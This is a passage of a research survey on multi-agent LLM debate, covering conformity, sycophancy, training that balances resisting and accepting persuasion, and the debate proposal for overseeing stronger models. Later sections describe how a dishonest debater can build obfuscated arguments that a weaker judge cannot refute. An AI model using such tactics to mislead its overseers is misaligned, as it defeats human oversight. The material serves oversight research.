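In another experiment, a clearly stronger model did better after arguing with a weaker one. Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, used 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One question is whether talent affects how hard students at elite institutions work, given that talent and hard work have a correlation of −0.66 among them. The correct answer is no. The correlation arises because admission takes talent or effort, so the less talented students who got in tend to be the ones who worked hard. In the debate on this question, DeepSeek-R1 mistook the correlation for causation, and Qwen3 explained the mistake.

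Here the stronger model corrected the weaker one, but the weaker model also helped the stronger. Over the whole set, the accuracy of Qwen3 32B rose from 84.16 to 89.41 percent, and that of DeepSeek-R1 32B rose from 78.03 to 87.45 percent. Qwen3 gained most on the hardest questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. Its accuracy on these rose from 71.53 to 80.35 percent.

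One model, chosen at random, answered first. The other looked for flaws in that answer but did not have to find any. If the second model disagreed, the first could defend its answer or change it, and the second replied last. The two failed to agree on only 148 questions.

Three differences help explain why a weaker partner helped here but did harm in the groups with Mistral. First, the gap between the models was much smaller. Qwen3 led DeepSeek-R1 by 6 points, while GPT-4o-mini led Mistral by nearly 49 on MMLU. Second, there were only two models, so the stronger one faced a single objection rather than a majority of two matching votes. Third, the questions were yes-or-no, so whenever the two models disagreed, one of them was right, and they could check which by going back to the causal diagram and the arithmetic.

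Both were also reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and Hussain and Nielbo have evidence that this can matter. They tried five prompts meant to make models more independent, all of which demanded an immediate answer. They found that when models got better at resisting wrong peers, they also accepted fewer corrections from right ones. Asking the models to reason first improved both resistance and acceptance of corrections, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, on the MMLU subjects where they could work out the answer. It did not improve both on GPQA and SimpleQA. If models can't work out the answer, reasoning gives them nothing reliable to weigh against their peers' opinions.

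However, Vamosi and Forkert mainly compare each model's answer after discussion with its own first answer. Some of Qwen3's 5-point gain may come from looking at the question again, which doesn't require a partner.

### Conformity, persuasion and second thoughts

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured the effect of asking models to reconsider their answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions and disagreed on a little over a thousand. On 1,040 of these, each copy answered again under three separate conditions, starting from its original answer each time. It either reconsidered on its own, saw the other four copies' answers, or saw both their answers and their reasons.

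The 5,200 responses can be sorted by what it took to change them. If a copy changed its answer on its own, the answer was unstable. If it kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's after seeing only the answers, without the reasons, Hao and colleagues count that as strict conformity. If it switched only after reading the reasons, they are the most likely cause.

| What it took to change the answer | Responses | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
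|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 (37%) | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 960 (18%) | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasons as well | 487 (9%) | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Another 1,687 responses (32 percent) never changed, and 143 fit none of these patterns. Hao and colleagues report a strict conformity rate of 29.3 percent because they divide the 960 cases by the 3,277 responses that were stable under reconsideration.

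Second thoughts produced by far the largest net gain, 275 right answers. Conformity produced a net gain of 54, and the changes that required reasons produced a net loss of 20. Conformity isn't always a failure, because other models' answers are evidence, as in the 80/60 pair, and a model that was wrong often did well to follow them. The changes attributed to reasons are a hard test for argument, since they exclude every case in which seeing the other models' answers alone had already changed a model's answer. Some of these changes are probably also due to chance, since on a different test, simply asking GPT-4o to answer again changed 9 percent of its answers.

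A model's peers can only correct it if at least one of them has the right answer. In 49 percent of the cases where a model kept a wrong answer after reconsidering, no peer was correct, and in only 11 percent were most peers correct. When Hao and colleagues composed the four peer answers themselves, GPT-4o was right 6 percent of the time with no correct peer, 14 percent with one, 61 percent with two, and 89 percent with three. A single correct peer made little difference, so a weaker model that is alone in being right may fail to correct the others.

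Discussion made the group no more accurate overall than reconsidering alone. Across all 4,900 questions, a vote on the first answers was right 76.22 percent of the time. The vote was right 77.35 percent of the time both after each copy had reconsidered alone and after a full exchange of reasons. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong. It also used 57 percent more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which largely determine the cost of running it.

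*The Cost of Consensus* made the same comparison with ten copies of a small model over three rounds. With each of three models on each of two tests, discussion scored lower than letting the copies revise alone, by 1.7 to 27.6 points, though for Llama the differences were too small to rule out chance. Discussion also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The largest gap was for Ministral-3-8B on a hard mathematics test. Copies that revised alone scored 48.3 percent, while those that read one another's work scored 20.7 percent and abandoned a right answer 70 percent of the time.

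The same test shows how easily the wrong baseline can make discussion look more effective than it is. Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.6 percent in a single attempt, and the group scored 58.8 percent after discussion. But copies that revised alone scored 61.0 percent, and copies that read solutions to unrelated problems scored 63.2 percent.

The newer models in the study by Hao and colleagues behave differently from GPT-4o and from one another. When reconsidering the disputed questions alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent. Hao and colleagues also picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed all three models the same wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted it 64 percent of the time, Qwen3-Plus 23 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 20 percent. When the peer added a plausible but false argument tailored to the question, the figures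 rose to 87, 54 and 37 percent respectively. Because the cases were chosen for GPT-4o's weakness, its figures overstate how easily it is misled in general.

### Dissent that stays private

A model with the right answer can't help the group if it doesn't share that answer. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for two answers in each round, one for the group and one in a separate query, where the models were told that nobody would see it. They point out that the private answer may not be what a model "really believes", but the two answers often differ in a revealing way.

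Their mathematical model needs three rates. The first, c, is how often a model that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. Some of those models also come to hold that answer in private, at a rate a. Models that state their own view may reconsider when they see others dissent, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them toward the truth. A small minority with the right answer then grows if

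(1 − c) × γ > c × a

The left side is what the group gains when members voice dissent, and the right side is what it loses when silent members adopt the majority view. Solving for c gives a critical rate of γ/(γ + a). For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the group can recover from a wrong majority if members hide their disagreement less than about 55 percent of the time.

To test this, Mansuri and colleagues gave groups of models tasks in which each member holds some of the clues and only the combined clues reveal the answer. Across nine models, groups gained less from discussion the further their rate of withholding was above the critical rate. The same pattern appeared on two of three outside tests. Models withheld less when asked for honest answers and more when asked to value cohesion.

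Silence was only part of the problem. In a follow-up with four models, the researchers forced every member to state the majority's answer, and the gain from discussion nearly vanished. But forcing every member to state its own answer helped only GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave the same answer in public and in private, so they had no hidden dissent to reveal.

The reasoning models withheld less information than the others, but they tended to share the clues that favored their own answer and keep back those that pointed elsewhere. They were also quicker to adopt the majority's answer in private as well. Switching their reasoning off made discussion more useful. A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict those for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. In the causal questions, both models had all the information and could check each other's work. Here the members depended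 on clues that others held, which they couldn't recover by reasoning if a partner didn't share them.

### A weaker speaker and a stronger listener

Few of these experiments test whether a weaker model can convince a stronger one. Hao and colleagues, Mansuri and colleagues, and *The Cost of Consensus* each used copies of a single model, and the peers in Hussain and Nielbo's study were fictitious. The relevant cases so far are GPT-4o-mini with Llama or Mistral, Qwen3 with DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4.1 mini in the logic puzzles.

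*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) adds four more and has the cleanest design. Each group had two copies of one model, the listeners, and one copy of another, the speaker. The researchers compared each mixed group with a group of three listeners and subtracted the all-listener group's gain, which removes the effect of models reconsidering their own answers.

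Three of the pairs with a weaker speaker discussed math questions. Qwen-7B spoke to Gemma-3-12B, Llama-8B to Qwen-7B, and GPT-4.1 to Gemini Flash, and the speakers trailed their listeners by 3.5 to 9.7 points. After one exchange, the listeners had gained half a point on average, compared with 9.6 points in six pairs with a stronger speaker.

The fourth pair shows why the gain was so small even when the listener took account of what the speaker said. Qwen-7B again spoke to Gemma-3-12B, this time on questions that require combining several facts, and Qwen was 10.8 points less accurate than Gemma. Gemma ended up right 62.5 percent of the time when it had been wrong and Qwen right, but only 4.9 percent of the time when both had been wrong. So the weaker model could convince the stronger one. Gemma's rate of correcting wrong answers rose by 9.7 points, but its rate of abandoning right ones also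 rose by 9.3 points, and overall accuracy improved by just 1.2 points.

Gemma would have needed to be choosier, and there is some evidence that listeners aren't. Nilayam and colleagues gave Qwen-7B two different stronger partners, Gemma-3-12B, which led it by 9 points, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which led by 21.5. Qwen-7B accepted correct answers from both at nearly the same rate, 62 and 60 percent. It gained 7.9 points from the first and 16.9 from the second because the second was right more often. Across the nine mathematical pairs, the gain was roughly the speaker's lead multiplied by this rate of acceptance, with the lead counted as zero if the speaker was weaker. (Part of that close fit is built in, since the gain and the acceptance rate come from the same answers.)

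Among 2026 models, too, the outcome depends heavily on which models are paired. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that attempts at persuasion barely influenced some models and influenced others a great deal. Few of the pairs had a weaker model trying to persuade a stronger one, and the speakers were pursuing an assigned outcome rather than the right answer, so the results are more about influence than accuracy.

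If discussion mostly passes on what one member already knows, a group shouldn't do better than its best member. In the five settings where Nilayam and colleagues could check, no group's majority beat the best score of its most influential member, even though other members had right answers that the group didn't use. Qwen3's rise to 89.41 percent after arguing with DeepSeek-R1 looks like an exception, but confirming that would require asking Qwen3 the same questions again and telling it that its first answer was disputed, without showing it DeepSeek-R1's arguments.

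## Teaching models when to change their minds

A model in a discussion can go wrong by giving up a right answer or by keeping a wrong one. With its weaker partner, Gemma-3-12B kept wrong answers less often but gave up right ones more often, so it gained little. It's easy to stop a model from giving up right answers by never letting it change its answer, but then it can't learn anything from the discussion.

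The right balance depends on the partner. Let r be the share of disputes in which the model is right, y the rate at which it gives up right answers, and c the rate at which it accepts valid corrections. The model gains from the exchange if

c / y > r / (1 − r)

In the 80/60 pair, the stronger model is right in 32 disputes and the weaker in 12. The stronger model therefore gains only if it accepts corrections more than 2.7 times as readily as it gives up right answers. The weaker model needs a ratio of only about 0.4, so it would gain even if it always switched to the stronger model's answer.

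### Persuasion-Balanced Training

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced the idea of training against both mistakes at once. Its method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, uses conversations between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, about trivia questions with known answers.

One question is which singer is the only one to have recorded three James Bond themes. The first model correctly answers Shirley Bassey, and the second answers Paul McCartney. The first model then writes two alternative replies, one when instructed to be receptive ("You're right") and one when instructed to resist. If the first model agrees, the conversation ends. If it resists, the second model writes three alternative continuations, which appeal to logic, emotion or its own credibility. The result is a tree of possible conversations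 up to four turns deep.

Each reply in the tree gets a score:

score = 1 if its own answer is correct (otherwise 0) + the scores of all direct replies to it

In the example, the reply that gives in scores 0. The reply that resists scores 3, with one point for its own answer and two because two of the three continuations switch to Bassey. The two replies become a training pair, and training makes the higher-scoring one more likely and the other less likely. When the model starts with the wrong answer and its partner has the right one, the preferred reply should accept the partner's answer. Pairs that teach resistance are more common, so the researchers discard some of them to balance the two kinds.

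As written, the scoring rule can also favor refusing a correct answer. Accepting the answer ends the conversation with one point, while refusing it keeps the conversation going and earns a point for each correct reply from the partner. This may be one reason the training improved resistance more than acceptance.

Before models had this training, the order in which they spoke affected their accuracy. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-8B with the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 trivia questions. Both models first answered independently, then took turns. After discussion, their average accuracy was about 75 percent when the weaker model spoke first and about 69 percent when the stronger one did. The first speaker was also the first to respond to the other's answer, and tended to be the one that gave way. The researchers put the loss from the worse order at 82 percent of the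 initial difference in accuracy between the two models.

After the 70B model received balanced training, the averages were 75 and 73 percent. On a test of commonsense reasoning, the two orders gave 78.5 and 73.2 percent before training and 77.7 and 78.5 percent afterward. In both cases, training raised the worse order to about the level of the better one but barely improved on the better one.

After training on resistance alone, the 70B model sometimes refused to answer. Its average accuracy on trivia before anyone challenged it fell from 73 to 44 percent, though the three training runs differed widely. When it was paired with the 8B model, average accuracy after discussion fell to 52 percent.

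The balanced version seems to have learned to compare how plausible the two answers are. The researchers could predict about 96 percent of the trained 8B model's decisions to switch or stay from just the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the partner sounded had no significant effect. This is a sensible rule, but a partner with a true but surprising answer will struggle to persuade the model.

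### Can training teach the difference?

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) put models under more sustained pressure in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. Their factual questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After answering, a model faced three rounds of arguments for a plausible wrong answer if it had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. Misleading arguments cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 56 to 27 percent, so it gave up about half of its right answers. It accepted 85 percent of corrections.

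Llama-3.1-8B agreed with nearly everything. Telling it to be cautious and weigh the evidence made almost no difference, so Tan and colleagues also trained it, once on resistance alone and once on both resistance and acceptance. The table compares the results with those of the earlier experiment. In the rows from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, the second column includes cases where the model gave no usable answer.

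| Model and training | Right answers given up (y) | Corrections accepted (c) | c / y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stengel-Eskin and colleagues** | | | |
| Llama 70B, original | 45% | 62% | 1.4 |
| Llama 70B, resistance only | 49% | 14% | 0.3 |
| Llama 70B, balanced | 20% | 69% | 3.5 |
| Llama 8B, original | 73% | 59% | 0.8 |
| Llama 8B, resistance only | 45% | 19% | 0.4 |
| Llama 8B, balanced | 38% | 60% | 1.6 |
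| **Tan and colleagues** | | | |
| Llama 8B, original | 97% | 99% | 1.0 |
| Llama 8B, resistance only | 7% | 14% | 2.2 |
| Llama 8B, balanced | 74% | 89% | 1.2 |

Only the balanced 70B model exceeds the threshold of 2.7 for the stronger member of the 80/60 pair. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the better training depends on the partner. A model that is right in half of its disputes gains about 8 right answers per 100 disputes with balanced training and about 4 with resistance training. A model that is right in 73 of 100 disputes loses 29 right answers with balanced training and only 1 with resistance training. After balanced training, the model still gives up three-quarters of its right answers, so it needs a partner that is usually right.

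Later work confirms that it is hard to correct one mistake without causing the other. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small models with two kinds of message. One suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", while the other supplied a reference note with relevant evidence. On a fact-checking test, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist the first kind reduced its yielding by 33 points, but also reduced its use of evidence by about 50 points. Training models both to resist pressure and to use evidence helped, but no model improved on both in all four tests.

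*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four ways of training a model to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. But the hints contained no evidence, so the model could tell correct hints from wrong ones only by using what it already knew. Ignoring both is reasonable unless the source is known to be reliable.

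Models with no special training differ in the same way. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), when a user contradicted the model's answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the same answer came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. Half of the suggested answers were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected many valid corrections. A test with only wrong suggestions would miss this drawback and make Opus 5 look better than Sonnet 5.

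It is possible to reduce both mistakes at once, though. Without retraining the model, *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) has it mark which words are pressure and which are information, then reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. Averaged over five models, this reduced yielding to pressure by 18.8 points and increased justified changes of mind by 5.5 points, compared with the best alternative. But in a debate both sides offer arguments, and it is harder to tell a sound argument from an unsound one than to tell an assertion from information.

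Giving models time to reason also helps. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models can't finish their reasoning, caving in and self-correction behave like one tendency, and suppressing either suppresses the other. When models have room to reason, the two tendencies become distinct and self-correction becomes the larger effect. This agrees with what Hussain and Nielbo found on questions the models could work out.

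### How to present a disagreement

How readily a model changes its answer also depends on how the disagreement is presented. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, collected cases in which two models gave different answers to the same multiple-choice question. They then showed one of the models the other's full reasoning in two ways. In the first, the reasoning came as a user's reply to the model's own answer. In the second, the model saw both answers in a single prompt and had to choose the more accurate one.

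GPT-4.1 adopted the rival answer 36.2 percent of the time when that answer came as a reply and 26.5 percent of the time when it judged the two answers side by side. All of the other seven models except GPT-4o mini also adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a reply. The replies in this comparison were neutrally worded, so the difference doesn't depend on a pushy tone.

Side-by-side judging made GPT-4.1 less likely to switch answers, whether or not switching was right. It gave up 13.4 percent of its right answers instead of 23.5, but accepted only 39.7 percent of corrections instead of 49.0. Across all eight models, the gap between corrections accepted and right answers given up widened from 21.1 to 24.6 percentage points. That improvement came from two Llama models, and the average gap for the other six hardly changed.

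A strong model with a weaker partner still benefits from being reluctant to change its mind. If GPT-4.1's rates applied to the 80/60 pair, then over 100 questions the stronger model would lose 1.6 right answers if its partner's objections came as replies, but gain 0.5 if it judged both answers side by side. The weaker model would gain 12.9 from replies and 11.1 from side-by-side judging. These figures are illustrative, since the rates would change with the partner, but they suggest that side-by-side judging matters most for the model that is more often right. In practice, each round of a deliberation could use a fresh prompt that lists the model's own earlier answer among the others.

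Tone also matters. The assertion "The answer should be C", with no reason given, persuaded the models 84.5 percent of the time, and they gave up 75.7 percent of their right answers. A neutral prompt with only the rival answer persuaded them 24.1 percent of the time, but it also reminded them to consider their own earlier analysis, so tone may not explain the whole difference. A debater may win just because it writes more bluntly than another, so a program could put all answers into the same form before passing them on.

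Newer evidence suggests that models yield to replies for reasons other than pleasing the user. Shapira and colleagues told four models from 2026 either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim was about equally persuasive in both cases. An apparently credible source also persuaded the models more than the user did. Ma and colleagues found that the same evidence corrected fewer mistakes when the user presented it as a personal opinion.

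When Shapira and colleagues told models how often a source had been right, the models followed it more often when the stated figure was higher. Including such figures in discussion prompts might help a strong model discount a weak partner and a weak model defer to a strong one, if the figures are accurate and the models weigh them correctly.

### A critic that doesn't know the answer

A weaker model may be more useful commenting on a stronger model's answer than proposing a rival one. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called weak-critic strong oversight, in which the strong model answers, the weak model comments, and the strong model revises. The weak model doesn't have to solve the problem or locate the error. It can say that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking, and this helps as long as it points the strong model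 in a direction that doesn't mislead.

On 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 71.7 percent alone and 75.0 percent after revising with comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which scored only 40 percent alone. The gain was two problems. When Phi-4-14B revised with comments from its 3.8-billion-parameter relative, its accuracy rose from 50.5 to 52.0 percent on hard science questions and from 61.6 to 72.1 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

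The strong model got a second attempt only when it had a critic, and Jin and colleagues didn't test how much it would improve by revising alone. They did test bad comments, choosing ones that had turned a right answer wrong where any existed. The model made 16 attempts per question and succeeded if any of them was right. On the science questions, the bad comments didn't help (83.3 percent, against 83.8 without a critic). On IFEval, they still raised the score from 77.8 to 88.0 percent, close to the 90.8 percent with ordinary comments, so much of the gain there may come from the second attempt and not from the advice.

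Jin and colleagues also train the strong model so that it no longer needs the critic. In each round of training, the model writes eight answers to a question, receives a comment on each and revises them. The researchers keep a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful as guidance. In the next step, called distillation, they run the model twice over its original answer, once with the comment in view and once without. At each word, training moves the probabilities the model gives without the comment toward those it gives with it, so the model learns to write as if it had already read the comment. The model then produces new answers, and the critic comments on the new mistakes.

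On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent. On a test of only 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2 to a peak of 42.7 percent but had fallen to 39.3 percent by the end. The filter also weakens the case for using this method to oversee superior models. Although the critic can work without the correct answer, the filter requires it because it keeps only comments that led to a correct revision.

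### Training one model to solve and to listen

*Learning from Self-Debate* trains a single model both to solve problems alone and to make use of other solutions. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and training skips problems on which all eight are right or all are wrong. The program then picks two of the solutions. In the more successful version, it picks one for each of the two most common answers. It shuffles their order so that the model can't simply learn to prefer the first, and the model reads both and solves the problem again. Its first and later solutions each earn a reward of +1 if correct and −1 if not.

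This method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, bases the reward only on the final answer and never directly rewards agreeing or resisting, so the model has to work out which solution to trust or whether to reject both. Like the scores in Persuasion-Balanced Training, the reward requires an answer key. The hope is that the skill carries over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

The comparison model received the same kind of reinforcement learning, but without debate. Five copies of that model, based on Qwen3-8B, averaged 54.2 percent on four mathematics tests when they simply voted and 53.6 percent after one round of discussion. With self-debate training, the figures were 56.7 and 61.6 percent. Of the 8-point improvement in the final score, 2.5 points came from better first answers and 5.5 came from discussion, which went from lowering the score by 0.6 points to raising it by 4.9.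 Single copies also improved, from 52.7 to 56.3 percent, though this may simply be because the extra solutions in training gave the model more practice.

The smaller models gained less. For Qwen3-4B, the average benefit of discussion rose from 0.1 to 3.5 points, but discussion still lowered the score on the easiest of the four tests.

More rounds don't keep adding to the gain. On three of the four tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell, both with and without the new training. *Learning from Self-Debate* offers two reasons. As a model accumulates evidence, each new assessment moves its belief less. The copies also read increasingly similar text, so their answers become more alike and a vote among them is worth less. If N voters' answers have a correlation of ρ, the paper's bound on the vote's error treats them as

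N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.5, five copies count as only 1.7. Even copies that have learned to weigh each other's reasons well should therefore vote after a round or two.

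## The 2018 proposal: two debaters before a weaker judge

Most of the training methods described so far need an answer key, because the reward depends on whether an answer is correct. Irving and colleagues proposed judged debate for questions without one, where the judge's verdict is the only feedback.

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. After training, developers can skip the debate and ask for an answer.

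The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, training models against equally strong opponents should make honesty the winning strategy, but otherwise it will make the models better liars. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as something to test in each setting, and later experiments with people and models have had mixed results.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen Bali after Bob's first statement and Alaska after Alice's reply, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

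The full case for Alaska or Bali is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. If both debaters choose their best moves, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better. This requires strict rules. Alice should lose if she answers "Bali" with "Hawaii", because she has abandoned Alaska. A debater also wins by refuting one of the opponent's arguments, however many others remain. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will find this second rule unnatural and still believe a convincing argument that nobody answered.

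### An experiment with six pixels

Language models were too weak to debate in words in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images instead. Both debaters could see a handwritten digit, but the judge, a small neural network, could not. The honest debater named the right digit and the liar named a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

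Given six random pixels and no debate, the judge recognized 59.4 percent of the digits. With debate, the honest debater won on 88.9 percent of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. An image counted as a win only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies about it. The liar had to commit to one digit at the start of each game. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

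Debate can expose a lie only if the rules let a debater present the evidence against it. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, for example, because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one could not show the dark gap where an 8 would have had a line.

A search program with full access to the judge chose each of the debaters' moves by trying 10,000 continuations, so no debater in this experiment learned to be honest. The results show what happens under nearly perfect play, but not whether training would lead to it.

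### From a million steps to one

Debaters can shorten a long calculation the same way they shorten the vacation question. Suppose an account starts at zero and goes through a million transactions, and Alice claims the final balance is $5,120. The judge has time to check only one addition.

Alice must also state the balance after 500,000 transactions, which Bob compares with his own figure. If her midpoint is wrong, the first half of her calculation contains an error. If only her final balance is wrong, the error is in the second half. Bob names a half, Alice states the balance in the middle of it, and they continue. Each round halves the number of transactions in dispute, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so 20 rounds leave a single transaction. The judge adds its amount to the balance before it and checks the result against Alice's balance after it.

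Alice can lie about every midpoint, but if the starting balance is true and the final one is false, at least one step between them must be false. If her claim is true and she reports every midpoint correctly, Bob has no false half to choose. The judge is left with almost no work, but Bob has to do the million additions himself to know which half is wrong.

### What the complexity classes mean

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, to analyze the limits of debate. They model the human judge as a fast program and ask which questions each arrangement can settle.

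| Who speaks | What decides the answer | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge's own calculation | P |
| One adviser | Whether any statement would convince the judge | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | Whether Alice has a statement that wins whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob in turn, for many rounds | Whether Alice can always find a winning reply | PSPACE |

P contains the questions a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. For questions in NP, finding the answer may be much harder, but a computer given the right hint can check a "yes" that quickly. For example, it may be hard to find a factor of a large number, but checking a proposed factor takes one division. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. One such question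 is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A judge who knows only the rules and how to count the score can settle it by watching two perfect players.

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for whom optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. "Optimal play" means that each debater always makes the best possible statement, however much computation it takes to find. Finding it takes a million additions in the account example, which is easy for a computer, but in Go it requires working through every possible continuation. The theorem also assumes that the judge never errs on the simple question left at the end.

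Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect real systems to answer everything in PSPACE. They hope that in practice the debaters' ability, rather than the judge's, will limit what debate can settle.

The judge may not even need to read much. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros or ones) that the judge must inspect to decide correctly. In their protocol, Alice writes out the result of every elementary step at once, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, this takes at most

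log₂(s) + 3

bits, or 23 for a million steps. Twenty of those bits say where to look, just as Bob's 20 choices of a half did. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit. There isn't much room for improvement, because any answer that depends on all n bits of a question requires the judge to inspect at least log₂(n).

These are bits, though, not human judgments or minutes. A person might need a second to check one addition and an afternoon to decide whether one inference in a legal argument is sound. The result also assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes.

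### Errors that nobody can find

Real debaters can't play optimally, and Barnes and Christiano explained why this matters in *Debate update* (2020). They ran debates on physics questions with people as both debaters and judges. Their target, set out in *Writeup*, was for judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They fixed several problems. For example, when a debater exploited an ambiguous statement, the opponent could question a copy of that debater saved at the time of the statement, which did not know how the debate had continued. But they had no fix for obfuscated arguments, their name for long arguments with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

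Suppose the question is whether a number with several hundred digits is prime, and the number is in fact the product of two large secret primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that this one isn't, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper range and says that neither range contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

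He can only guess, and a 2,048-bit number requires about a thousand correct guesses in a row. Even 20 in a row would happen in only about one in a million debates. In nearly every debate, he ends up pointing to a small range that contains no factor, and the judge rules for Alice.

Bob has good grounds for saying that there is an error somewhere, but that isn't enough for the judge to rule against Alice, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long and correct argument. In both cases, one debater says that the argument is probably sound and the other says that it contains an error in an unknown place. Checking individual steps would rarely help the judge tell the cases apart, because almost every step in the false argument is right.

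Barnes and Christiano didn't expect factoring itself to cause trouble, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They worried more that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they studied. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if its answer is wrong, then defends that claim with another chosen the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false claims to support almost any conclusion. Even the debater doesn't know which claims are false, so questioning it won't reveal them.

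If the debaters have limited computing power, debate can be trusted only for arguments in which a random search would find an error if the conclusion were wrong. Such an argument is either small or so robust that its conclusion could be wrong only if many of its parts were. In complexity theory terms, the class of problems that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can make random choices.

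### Writing everything down

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and names a step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, while the judge does far less. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, since any error in a complete argument appears in a step that the honest debater can name.

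Many steps depend on human judgment, and people don't always agree. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search for studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest. Alice carries out the plan and records her evidence for every step. When she discards a study, she must also state the probability that a person would agree it is flawed, such as 3/4.

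If Bob objects, human raters answer that one question. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. If he doesn't object, they jointly draw a random number that neither can rig. They use it to settle whether the study counts as flawed, with the probability Alice stated, and the analysis continues.

The number of human judgments needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If changing every rater's probabilities by at most one percentage point can change the probability of the final conclusion by at most K points, the number of judgments grows with K². It stays constant as the argument gets longer, provided that K does. Even if K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it has to detect a discrepancy of one part in 600. Brown-Cohen and co-authors chose these constants for the proof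 rather than for practical use, and their computer-checked version of the theorem has different ones.

The guarantee holds only if there is a complete argument that people could check with enough time, Alice can produce it, and the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. The requirement to write everything down is the hardest to meet. A model that submits a large change to a program would have to explain why every piece of it works, before anyone objects. The 2018 proposal was attractive because debaters could skip nearly all of this explanation.

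### Estimating the error instead of finding it

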